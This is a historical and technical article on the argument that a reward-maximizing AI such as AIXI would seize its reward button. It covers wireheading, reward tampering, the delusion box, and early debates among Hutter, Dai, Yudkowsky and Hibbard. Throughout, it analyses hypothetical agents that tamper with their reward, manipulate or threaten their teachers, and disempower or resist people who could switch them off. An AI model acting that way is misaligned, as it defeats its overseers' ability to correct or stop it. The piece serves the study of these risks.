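# The argument that a reward-maximizing AI would seize its reward button: its history from AIXI to 2022, and its reception

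## The argument in three steps, and the machine it was first made about

The reward-button argument in AI safety concerns machines that maximize a reward, a number meant to measure how well the machine is doing. It concludes that a capable enough machine of this kind would take control of the number, and would then overpower anyone who could take that control away. Researchers first discussed the danger in relation to AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward maximizer that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter published the peer-reviewed version with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne in 2022.

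Suppose a machine tidies a workshop while a person sits at a table with a button on it. When she likes the result, she presses the button and a wire carries a 1 to the machine; the rest of the time it receives a 0. The machine picks the actions that it expects to bring the most 1s. While it is clumsy and knows little, it can get them only by tidying. Once it understands what the button does and has an arm that reaches the table, it can press the button itself, which brings more 1s because the person is sometimes dissatisfied or asleep. But she can still cut the wire or switch the machine off, which would stop the 1s, so a machine that plans far enough ahead has a reason to prevent her from doing either. This requires no malice or malfunction, because the machine is maximizing the number that its builders set it to maximize.

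### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies such machines. Researchers call the machine an agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. They divide time into cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything it has done and perceived so far. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of the rewards the agent will collect by following it, and the best agent is the one whose policy has the highest value.

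Rewards may be rare. An agent that plays chess repeatedly, and is rewarded only when it wins a game, earns nothing for nearly every move. If it cared only about the next cycle's reward, it would play terribly. So the agent has to plan, and the number of cycles it plans over is its horizon. Designers often replace a sharp cutoff with discounting, which multiplies a reward *t* cycles ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 cycles away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now, and the agent looks ahead roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100, cycles.

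The choice of horizon can change an agent's behavior completely. In Hutter's example, an agent can take *l* days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ days of uninterrupted work, and only the holidays bring reward. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first. An agent that lives forever can always gain by working a little more before it stops, so it never takes the holiday. A far-sighted reward maximizer will go through a long stretch without reward to get a larger reward later.

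### AIXI's rule

AIXI is an agent of this kind with unlimited computing power and almost no prior knowledge of its environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *k* is the current cycle, *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life, and *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards.

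The line is easiest to read from the right. The letter *q* stands for a computer program and $\ell(q)$ for its length in bits. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The condition under the last sum picks out every program that, given the agent's actions, would print exactly this sequence of observations and rewards. Each such program is a candidate for the world the agent lives in, and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations start with far more weight. The agent learns only by eliminating programs, each as soon as its output differs from what the agent has perceived.

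The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come back, and each maximum assumes that the agent will then choose its best action, much as a chess program works through its own moves and the replies to them. The "arg max" at the far left returns the action to take now. In short, the agent considers every program that could be the environment, gives shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward.

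No real computer can run this rule, because there are infinitely many programs and a computation can only approach the right answer. Hutter describes a scaled-down version that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. But researchers mainly use AIXI and its variants, called universal agents, to reason about what a reward maximizer of unlimited intelligence would do. Hutter, Quarel and Catt's 2024 textbook on the subject still treats AIXI as the theoretical gold standard of intelligent behavior.

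The reward-button argument depends on where the reward appears in the formula. The agent receives the reward with the observation, as part of what it perceives, and the bracket adds up the rewards received. No symbol stands for the task itself, such as a tidy workshop. In the first AIXI paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter explained that people would be the environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But the formula doesn't guarantee that people will keep dictating it. The link between the reward and their wishes is a fact about the environment, which the agent can learn and act on like any other. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which is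 the number that reaches the agent and the one AIXI maximizes.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it, like a player in front of a video game. AIXI cannot represent a change to its own workings, which limits what the model can be used to show. The workshop story fits the formula because the button, the wire and the person are all inside the environment, but a story in which the agent overwrites a cell in its own memory fits less well.

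### Wireheading, and what it leaves out

Long before AIXI, psychologists had watched animals work for the reward signal itself. The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains, which Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Thompson (1999), in the memoir *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account of how a rat kept returning to the corner of a box where it had received a mild shock to the brain, and how the experimenters could then lead it almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction with another small shock. This was reinforcement learning with a person controlling the reward. The experimenters then gave the rats a lever that delivered the stimulation, and the first rat pressed it about every five seconds. In another test, they starved a rat for a day and put it on a T-shaped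 platform with food at both ends and stimulation halfway down one arm. The rat stopped halfway every time and never went on to the food.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that one rat pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they bore far more painful shocks than hungry rats would for food.

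Retellings tend to exaggerate these results. Williams (2019), in *On 'modified human agents'*, describes rats that went on indefinitely, whatever their need for rest or food, and Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. The 26-hour rat did sleep. The effect also depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, in the forebrain, pressed the lever 1,000 times when it had access for one hour a day, and still only 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24. When the experimenters switched off the current in the first lever experiment, the rat tried about seven more times and went to sleep. It did nothing to the experimenters, presumably because it didn't know the current came from them. The experiments are good evidence that an animal can prefer a signal to the thing the signal normally stands for, but they give no evidence of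 what a creature that understood the apparatus would do to the people in charge of it.

AI researchers have several overlapping terms for the machine's version. Reward hacking is the broadest, and means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. A machine that sweeps the mess under a rug is hacking its reward, even though the button and the wire still work as before. Reward tampering is narrower, and means changing the process that computes or delivers the reward, or the inputs to that process. The machine tampers if it rewires the button, or if it holds a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera the person watches through. Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the signal instead of doing the task, as the machine does when it presses the button itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, describes wireheading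 as a form of reward hacking that seems particularly difficult to avoid.

Authors draw the lines in different places. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into tampering and "gaming", where the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls that division somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could itself forbid tampering if the state it evaluates includes the effects of tampering. Some real cases are hard to classify. One robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it, which could be called either gaming or tampering with the reward's input. The distinction still matters in practice. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, argue that today's reward hacking calls for a better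 description of the task, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal.

None of these words implies a takeover. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can permanently set its reward to the largest number the program can handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>. This is a pure case of wireheading, and it is harmless because no other agent is on the grid and nobody can take the tile away. A machine that pressed its own button and then sat still would be useless, but its owners could unplug it and try again. The claim that it would stop them needs a separate defense.

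### The three steps

Taken apart, the argument makes three claims:

1. The agent aims at reward. It chooses its actions because it expects them to raise the number it receives.
2. Controlling the reward channel, the physical route by which reward reaches the agent, yields more reward than doing the task.
3. Keeping that control requires disempowering people.

AIXI aims at reward by definition. So does any "RL agent" as Everitt and colleagues use the term, since they apply it to anything that optimizes a reward signal. Training a neural network with rewards makes the behavior that scored well more likely, but the resulting network doesn't aim at reward by definition. What it aims at, if anything, is a question of fact.

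The claim that control pays better than the task has a short proof under the right assumptions. Africa and Ting let rewards run from 0 to 1 and suppose that one action, always available, makes the agent observe a reward of 1, while honest work brings at most some $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. An agent that tampers in every cycle collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no agent can collect more. An agent that works for a single cycle and then does as well as possible collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

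$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0,$$

so tampering wins at every discount rate, even for an agent that hardly looks ahead.

The argument depends mostly on its assumptions. Gaining real control of a reward channel might take time. If tidying brings an average reward of 0.5 per cycle, and seizing the button takes 20 cycles with no reward and then brings 1 per cycle, seizing it yields more total reward only for an agent with a horizon of more than 40 cycles. The attempt might also fail, and an agent that expected to fail would go on tidying.

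The assumption that tampering is *always* available depends on what people can do. In the workshop, it is false as long as the person can cut the wire, so an agent could make it true by removing her power to do so. The third claim is about whether that takes a locked door or control over everyone who might one day break the lock, and the proof doesn't address this question.

An author can therefore accept one step and reject the next. The AI researcher Alex Turner denies that reward training generally produces agents that aim at reward. Everitt and colleagues assume agents that do, and look for designs under which these agents gain nothing by tampering. Hutter's AIXI aims at reward by construction, but in 2012 he thought it would probably not hack its own reward. The consequences also depend on which step fails. If agents don't aim at reward, the whole argument fails. If only the claim about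 disempowering people is wrong, the machine stops doing its task but people can still switch it off.

### Timeline, 2000 to 2022

- 2000: Hutter publishes the first AIXI paper, in which the reward is still called "credit".
- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses wireheading in *Creating Friendly AI*.
- 2005: Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* sets out the theory in full.
- 2008: Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* treats wireheading as a problem for goal-seeking systems.
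- 2011: Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analyze agents that can rewrite their own observations.
- 2012: Hutter lists threats against the teacher among the open questions about AIXI.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brings the subject to a general readership.
- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* puts reward hacking on the agenda of mainstream machine learning.
- 2019: Stuart Russell takes up the problem in *Human Compatible*.
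- 2021: Everitt and colleagues publish design principles against reward tampering.
- July 2022: Turner argues that reward is not what trained agents optimize.
- August 2022: Cohen, Hutter and Osborne publish the peer-reviewed version of the argument.
- September 2022: The press picks up their paper.

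## Early warnings about AIXI, and Hutter's different view, 2000 to 2012

In the first AIXI paper, Hutter assumed that people would give the agent its reward and so control what it learned to do. Two years later, a reader told him that a clever enough agent would find a way around them. Most of the discussion over the next decade took place on mailing lists and forums, and by 2012 the people involved disagreed about who had said what. Many of their messages survive with dates, so most of the order of events is known.

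### The first warnings, 2001 and 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a researcher at the nonprofit Singularity Institute, set out at book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* how to design an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. He listed wireheading among the problems of a "seed AI", one that rewrites its own design, and he thought designers should assume that they could not restrain such a system by force. He also discussed an AI that someone asks to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into computing hardware. This example involves no reward button, and people die because the AI needs raw material.

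The programmer and cryptographer Wei Dai wrote the earliest known message that raises the reward problem with Hutter himself. On April 17, 2002, Dai (2002) opened a thread called *decision theory papers* on a mailing list about the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. A week later Hutter described AIXI there and said he would be pleased to see the list discuss it, and Dai replied the next day.

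AIXI's reward comes from its environment, so Dai argued that what people really want from the agent has to be encoded there, in whatever judges the agent's decisions. He wrote that unless the judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit weaknesses in the judging and collect rewards without achieving anything real, as drug abusers do. Assuming a smart enough judge doesn't help, since someone would then have to build it.

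Dai's remedy was to have the agent itself judge the state of the world, not the information it receives. People care about things they will never perceive, such as what happens after they die. But Dai expected this to be very difficult to build into an agent, because it would mean working with the internal states of arbitrary programs, and there was very little theory about those. A program can predict every image from the workshop camera without containing any part that a designer could label "the floor is tidy", which leaves nothing to attach the goal to. In 2012 Yudkowsky still called this an unsolved problem. He suggested starting with a toy universe like the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells evolve on a grid by simple rules. The task would be to specify an agent that really aims to make a certain moving pattern, whatever its inputs show.

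In early 2011, Dai recalled on the forum LessWrong that he had made the argument to Hutter in 2002 and that Hutter had not responded. Dai's message of April 25, 2002 fits that description. It covers the first two steps of the reward-button argument, since Dai assumed that the agent maximizes reward and argued that cheating the judge would increase that reward. He did not suggest that the agent would act against people who might stop it.

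### A different flaw, 2003

In 2003, Yudkowsky criticized AIXI on another mailing list, this one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), largely for a different reason. He focused on AIXI-tl, a version that Hutter had made computable by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. Yudkowsky said that a human could earn more reward than AIXI-tl at a certain fair, physically possible task, and he stressed that this had nothing to do with whether the system was friendly. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that the task involved mathematical statements that are true but unprovable within a given system. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI-tl would probably do far better than people at those.

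The task he had in mind was a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Each of two players can either keep 1 point or have 3 points sent to the other. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 point more by keeping. But two copies of the same program in the same position will make the same choice, so they get 3 points each if they send and 1 each if they keep. A player that recognized its copy would send. AIXI treats the other player as part of its environment and cannot represent that the other is running AIXI's own rule, so it keeps the point and ends up with 1.

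In this case AIXI's mistake reduces its reward, whereas the reward-button argument concerns an agent that gets more reward than its builders intended. Both problems arise because AIXI is outside its environment, but an agent could have either without the other. They have also been easy to confuse. In 2011, when LessWrong readers were looking for Yudkowsky's critique of AIXI, someone pointed them to the 2003 debate, and Dai had to explain that he meant a different argument.

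Hutter kept a web page of excerpts from the list, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. The writers he quoted mostly discuss whether anything like AIXI could run on a real computer, and none mentions an agent that seizes its reward. Hutter chose the excerpts, so they are weak evidence of what the whole list discussed, but they suggest that computability was the objection he heard most.

By October 2004, Yudkowsky and Dai were discussing a related problem in the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a colleague of Hutter's. Schmidhuber had proposed a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Yudkowsky (2004) considered keeping the proof checker separate from the parts the program could rewrite. Dai thought this was unnecessary if the designers chose the checker's starting axioms carefully.

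### Hutter on teachers, threats and drugs

Hutter had meanwhile published his own view, in one paragraph on pages 238 and 239 of his 2005 book. Nearly the same paragraph appears in his earlier introduction to AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Just before that paragraph, he discusses a robot that starts with no knowledge. It may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and then it never gets any reward again. Because it has no chance to learn from the mistake, Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to keep itself going.

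He then considered two situations. In the first, humans give the reward, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase it by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human "teachers". Hutter called this a general social problem that any successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI, because "every intelligence superior to humans is capable of manipulating the latter". In the second, there are no humans to manipulate, for instance because the reward is tied to the agent's survival, and AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. Hutter thought it would probably not do so, since hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

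Later readers have often taken Hutter's remark about drugs as his answer to the whole argument, but he made it only about the case without humans. His remarks about manipulation and threats apply to the workshop, where a person holds the button, and he offered no reassurance there. Still, what he described falls well short of a takeover. An agent that threatens its teacher still needs her alive and able to press the button, whereas an agent that can press the button itself does not.

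His claim that the problem has nothing specifically to do with AIXI is only partly right. Any intelligence greater than ours might be able to manipulate us, but its goals determine whether it has a reason to. AIXI always has a reason because it maximizes reward.

The comparison with drugs depends on what a drug does to the person who takes it. Heroin damages health and judgment, and it makes the next dose harder to pay for. Suppose an agent with 1,000 cycles left would earn an average reward of 0.5 per cycle by honest work, or 500 in total, and 1 per cycle by hacking. If hacking makes the agent break down within 500 cycles, honest work earns at least as much and Hutter is right. If the agent stays intact, hacking earns 1,000. Holding down the reward button with a brick doesn't make the machine less intelligent, and a high reward doesn't stop it from charging its battery or planning for emergencies.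 It would have more reason to do both, because more reward is at stake. Dai, who learned of Hutter's paragraph only in 2011, agreed with this reply.

People also have reasons that AIXI lacks for refusing a drug. A person might turn down a perfectly safe pill that produced lifelong bliss because she wants to raise her children or finish her book, not merely to feel as though she had. Dai said in his 2002 message that the model left out this kind of concern.

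Hutter's view also requires AIXI to understand that its life can end, since his AIXI holds back from hacking because it expects hacking to shorten its life. The dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* argues that it can't understand this, because no hypothesis available to AIXI includes the fact that a physical object stores its memories. One speaker proposes that people teach it caution by lowering the reward a little whenever it starts to lift an anvil over its own head. That might work while people control the reward, but not once the agent does. Hutter could answer that AIXI only has to predict that some actions lead to a long run of zero rewards, which its programs can represent without any understanding of death. But it would have to learn which actions those are, perhaps by watching other machines fail, and his own example of the battery shows how hard that is to learn firsthand.

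So the drug analogy is a reason to expect restraint only where hacking damages the agent or puts its future reward at risk. In the workshop, the main risk to that reward is the person who can cut the wire. The agent could leave the button alone, as Hutter's analogy suggests, or first make sure she can't cut the wire. His paragraph gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on training by reinforcement, 2003 to 2006

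Hutter defined AIXI to maximize reward, whereas Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Yudkowsky argued about systems that would acquire their aims through training. Hibbard believed that brains work by reinforcement learning, and that the way to make AI safe was to choose the right things to reinforce. In 2003 he warned that corporations would train their machines to seek profit and governments would train theirs to seek power, and he called for regulation to prevent it. Yudkowsky (2003) thought this missed the danger. He replied that anyone fighting over which values an AI should have "is simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", since nobody yet knew how to give an AI *any* chosen set of values.

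The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's work as an example of technical failure. In a 2001 article, Hibbard had proposed building machines that recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and reinforcing whichever of their behaviors produced it. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected to being singled out, and Yudkowsky (2006) explained on June 6 that he had chosen Hibbard because Hibbard had published the idea.

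In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario self-contradictory because it required a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky's message of June 12 best answers this. He wrote that any competent system can tell human smiles from smiley faces, but that this ability doesn't determine whether it will put them in the same group. In his example, a system is trained on three human smiles marked "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". Later, when it is far more intelligent, it encounters new smiles, tiny smiley faces, galaxies and nanofactories. One rule that fits all the training examples counts only human smiles as plus, and another counts smiley faces too. Nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the trainers had in mind, and a more intelligent system would still lack that information. Yudkowsky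 compared this to a much-repeated story about an army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days instead.

Hibbard had revised his proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what counts as happiness, with human agreement as the reinforcement. In his June 15 reply, he argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do. He also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency. Yudkowsky had said that reinforcement learning was not enough to produce intelligence, and Hibbard wrote that if so, a machine built on reinforcement learning would be no threat.

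Hibbard is persuasive about what such a machine would know, since a superintelligence could surely predict how people would label a picture. But his argument needs the machine to act on those labels, and it is rewarded for a sign of agreement that reaches it from outside. Yudkowsky had already described how that could go wrong, with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" replacing the people who say it. A machine that wanted the sound would not be stopped by knowing that a speaker is not a person, and the speakers would serve the same purpose as the workshop machine's button.

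Hibbard saw that a reward for happiness could be dangerous. One of the safeguards he listed was to have the machine count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing miserable people.

Yudkowsky's point about the two rules also raises a problem for the reward-button argument. If training does not determine whether a system will pursue smiles or smiley faces, it also does not determine whether the system will pursue the reward itself.

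### The dispute of 2012

By the time of the LessWrong discussion in early 2011, the argument about AIXI had gained its third step. Dai remembered a recent talk in which the speaker said AIXI would get rid of all humans and then put a brick on the reward button. He had thought the speaker was Yudkowsky, but he checked and found it was another LessWrong contributor, known as Roko.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute. In his reply, Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers rarely describe their designs precisely enough for anyone to show them the danger, but he named Hutter as an exception. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter, after some discussion with people from the institute, had realized that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". This mattered because Karnofsky doubted the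 institute's expertise, and the institute had apparently convinced a leading theorist.

Carl Shulman, a researcher connected with the institute, made a similar but more careful claim. He wrote that nobody had proved what a real machine based on AIXI would do, but that Yudkowsky had argued informally that AIXI would choose to control its own inputs. According to Shulman, this argument had convinced "the AIXI originators" before the first formal results appeared in 2011, in papers by Ring and Orseau and by Daniel Dewey.

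A LessWrong user who knew Hutter slightly found these statements hard to reconcile with the person they knew and asked Shulman for a source. Shulman recalled overhearing part of a conversation at a conference a few years earlier, in which Schmidhuber had resisted Yudkowsky's argument and later agreed with it. The user then wrote to Hutter, who answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Hutter added that he had no time for blog discussions, referred readers to his paper from that year on whether intelligence can explode, and allowed the user to correct the record.

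Yudkowsky urged the user to publish all of this. He said he had noticed that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions and then need convincing again. He added that people often believe they have always held their current view, which could explain the denial. He granted that he might have misremembered the episode, but he recalled "pretty strongly" that Hutter had responded to the concern by inventing a modified AIXI that gave almost no weight to anything beyond the next few seconds. Yudkowsky called it the Azathoth Equation and said he would be surprised if Hutter didn't remember it. He proposed that they settle the matter in a recorded public conversation.

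Hutter's published statements support his own account. The 2005 book allows that AIXI might threaten its teachers but says it would probably not hack its reward. According to one LessWrong participant, Hutter told an audience in 2010 that he could prove this in some cases but not all. His 2012 overview of the field lists threats against the teacher among the open questions. Neither the book nor the overview says that AIXI would kill anyone. Shulman's recollection is about a different man, so it cannot confirm what Yudkowsky wrote.

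No recording or notes of the private conversations have surfaced. Hutter could have agreed with Yudkowsky at the time and later changed his mind, or Yudkowsky could have mistaken politeness for agreement. Hutter's part in the 2022 paper doesn't settle which, because it came ten years after his denial. But he clearly didn't depend on the institute for the idea that agents might turn on their teachers. Dai had written to him in 2002 about agents that cheat their evaluators, and by 2005 Hutter had published his own paragraph about manipulation and threats.

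### The Azathoth Equation

Yudkowsky said that AIXI with a modified discount rate would stay in its box pressing its button as long as it didn't expect anyone to disturb it within the next five seconds. Some arithmetic shows why changing the discount rate would have this effect.

Suppose that the agent already controls its button and gets a reward of 1 every second. It foresees that in *n* seconds someone will switch it off for good, and it can prevent this by leaving the button for one second, which costs it 1. Prevention saves all the reward from second *n* onward, which is worth

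$$\gamma^n+\gamma^{n+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, that is more than 1 for any interruption up to 458 seconds (over seven minutes) away, so the agent will act against any threat within that time. With $\gamma = 0.75$, it is 1.27 at four seconds and 0.95 at five, so the agent will defend itself against someone four seconds from the switch but not someone five seconds away.

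The same discount makes the agent less likely to seize the button to begin with. If honest work brings 0.5 per second, the future is worth 2 to an agent with $\gamma = 0.75$. If taking control required 20 seconds without reward, it would be worth only about 0.01, so the agent would keep working. It would seize the button only if that took no more than two seconds.

If Hutter did propose this, he must have accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that a more far-sighted AIXI might act against people who were going to disturb it, though he need not have thought this likely. Even with this remedy, the agent is still dangerous to anyone within a few seconds of the switch, and its short-sightedness makes it not much use for work that takes planning. If it made one chess move per second, a win 40 moves away would count for about a hundred-thousandth as much as an immediate one.

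## Formal analyses of agents that can alter their own reward, 2011 to 2021

Until 2011, the case against AIXI consisted mostly of emails and forum posts. That year, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau presented a mathematical treatment of it at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and Daniel Dewey presented another. Both papers supported the second step of the argument, that controlling the reward channel yields more reward than doing the task. Over the next ten years, other researchers, including Hutter, looked for designs that would give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward.

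### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau took an agent like AIXI and put a device, which they named the delusion box, between it and the world. Each observation from the world passes through a function *d* that can change it before it reaches the agent. The agent itself writes *d*, so each action combines an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, with a small program for the box. At the start, the program lets everything through unchanged. In the workshop, the box would be a pair of goggles that the machine can leave clear or program to display a tidy room and a reward of 1.

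Ring and Orseau compared four agents that predict and plan in the same way but count different things as success:

- The reward-seeking agent adds up the rewards it receives over a fixed number of future steps. AIXI is an agent of this kind.
- The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the score.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
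- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate worlds as it can by some distant date.

For the reward-seeking agent, let *P* be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least *P* per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay full reward for honest work. Using the box is better once

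$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\quad\text{which means}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects 0.8 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 83 percent sure the box exists. It may well do so earlier, because both assumptions about the case without a box favor honest work.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box to fake success sooner than it could really succeed. Suppose it needs ten steps of real work to produce the observations that count as reaching the goal, and the box could display them in three. Faking is then worth $2^{-3}$ if the box exists, and real work is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent prefers the box if the probability that it exists is above $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1 percent. The prediction-seeking agent has the box show something perfectly predictable, such as a blank screen, because the real world sometimes surprises it.

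The knowledge-seeking agent learns almost nothing from observations it has programmed itself. It already knows what they will be, so they can't tell it which of the many possible worlds with a delusion box it lives in. Ring and Orseau concluded only that this agent would not use the box *consistently*, which leaves room for an occasional experiment with it. They argued this for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment.

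The box doesn't affect the three agents that use it equally. The reward is a separate part of the observation, so the reward-seeking agent can overwrite that part and still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau thought these two resemble human drug users more closely, since the reward-seeking agent keeps its reason and its senses. It is also the most worrying of the three, because it can go on planning.

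Ring and Orseau suggested that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It is hard to see how anyone would get such an agent to do ordinary tasks, and Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), describes the agent's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, as very specialized. In AIXIjs, a 2017 software demonstration, two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent that started next to a source of random noise watched the noise instead of exploring, because they could never predict it. Only an agent that counted changes in its own beliefs ignored the noise and explored normally.

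### When looking for the box pays

Ring and Orseau presented their results as "statements" with "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wrote that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". One gap is that Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the delusion box as the argument requires. A real agent would have to find the box first, and it would earn no reward while looking.

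In an example with invented numbers, an agent has 1,000 steps left. Honest work earns a reward of 0.8 a step, or 800 in total. A delusion box would give 1 a step, but the agent must spend 50 steps without reward to find out whether there is one. If it finds the box, it collects 950. If there is no box, it goes back to work and ends with 760. Searching therefore gains 150 or loses 40, so it raises expected reward if the probability that the box exists is above 40/190, or about 21 percent. This threshold is much lower than 83 percent because this agent returns to work when it finds nothing.

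The agent has more reason to search when it has more steps left. With 10,000 steps left, a 2 percent chance that the box exists is enough to justify the search, but with fewer than 250 left, the agent should keep working even if it is certain that the box exists. A higher reward for honest work makes the search less worthwhile. If that reward were 0.99 a step, an agent with 1,000 steps left would never search. Supervision also discourages searching. If there is a one in ten chance that people notice the search and switch the agent off for good before it receives any more reward, the threshold in the original example rises from 21 percent to 68 percent.

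All of this assumes that the maximum reward is modest. If the box in the example gave as much reward per step as the special tile in AIXIjs, about 10<sup>16</sup>, the search would be worthwhile at any probability above about 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup>.

An agent might also never investigate its reward channel. One AIXIjs agent starts out nearly certain that the squares around it are traps, which would give it a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in its corner is 1 per step, so it waits there for the whole run and never learns that there are no traps. An agent with similar beliefs about the wiring behind its camera would leave its reward channel alone, but it would do its job poorly if it were that cautious about everything.

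In the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper, nothing can harm the agent or take away its delusion box. In the second half, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's program. In the simple case they worked through, the only possible replacement is a useless program that always receives a reward of 0. An agent with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 for as long as its program stays intact, and 0 afterward. An agent whose only task was to survive would get the same score, so the same behavior is best for both. The goal-seeking agent's behavior is less clear, but Ring and Orseau thought it might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which it could reach "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". They didn't discuss whether people would be among the threats.

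### Dewey on agents that change their surroundings

Ring and Orseau's agent can satisfy itself by changing what reaches its senses, whereas Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) considered agents that change the world. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Because people have other goals, he argued, such agents will often work at cross-purposes with them. In Hibbard's summary, the agents will alter their environments to get reward, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted.

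In the workshop, this is the difference between a machine that puts on goggles and a machine that takes over the table with the button on it. Putting on the goggles harms no one directly, but a person sits at the table, and she is part of the surroundings that the machine might change.

Dewey contrasted reward maximizers with agents that apply their own utility function to their whole history of observations and actions. In April 2011, Hibbard responded to a draft by arguing that the contrast was empty, because one could define a reward equal to the output of the utility function, and the two kinds of agent would then behave identically. Dewey answered that a reward, in this framework, has to come from the environment, and a designer can't make a calculated quantity a reward just by defining it as one. Another critic, Curt Welch, pointed out that some hardware must calculate the utility,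 and that an intelligent agent could tamper with it. Dewey asked why it would, since a reward maximizer cares about what its rewarder will do in the future, but an agent with a utility function judges the future by its current function, and by that standard, rewriting the function usually achieves nothing.

This is a good reply to Welch, and several later designs depend on it. It doesn't help with false observations, because a function that scores only what the agent observes gives a convincing fake the same score as the real thing.

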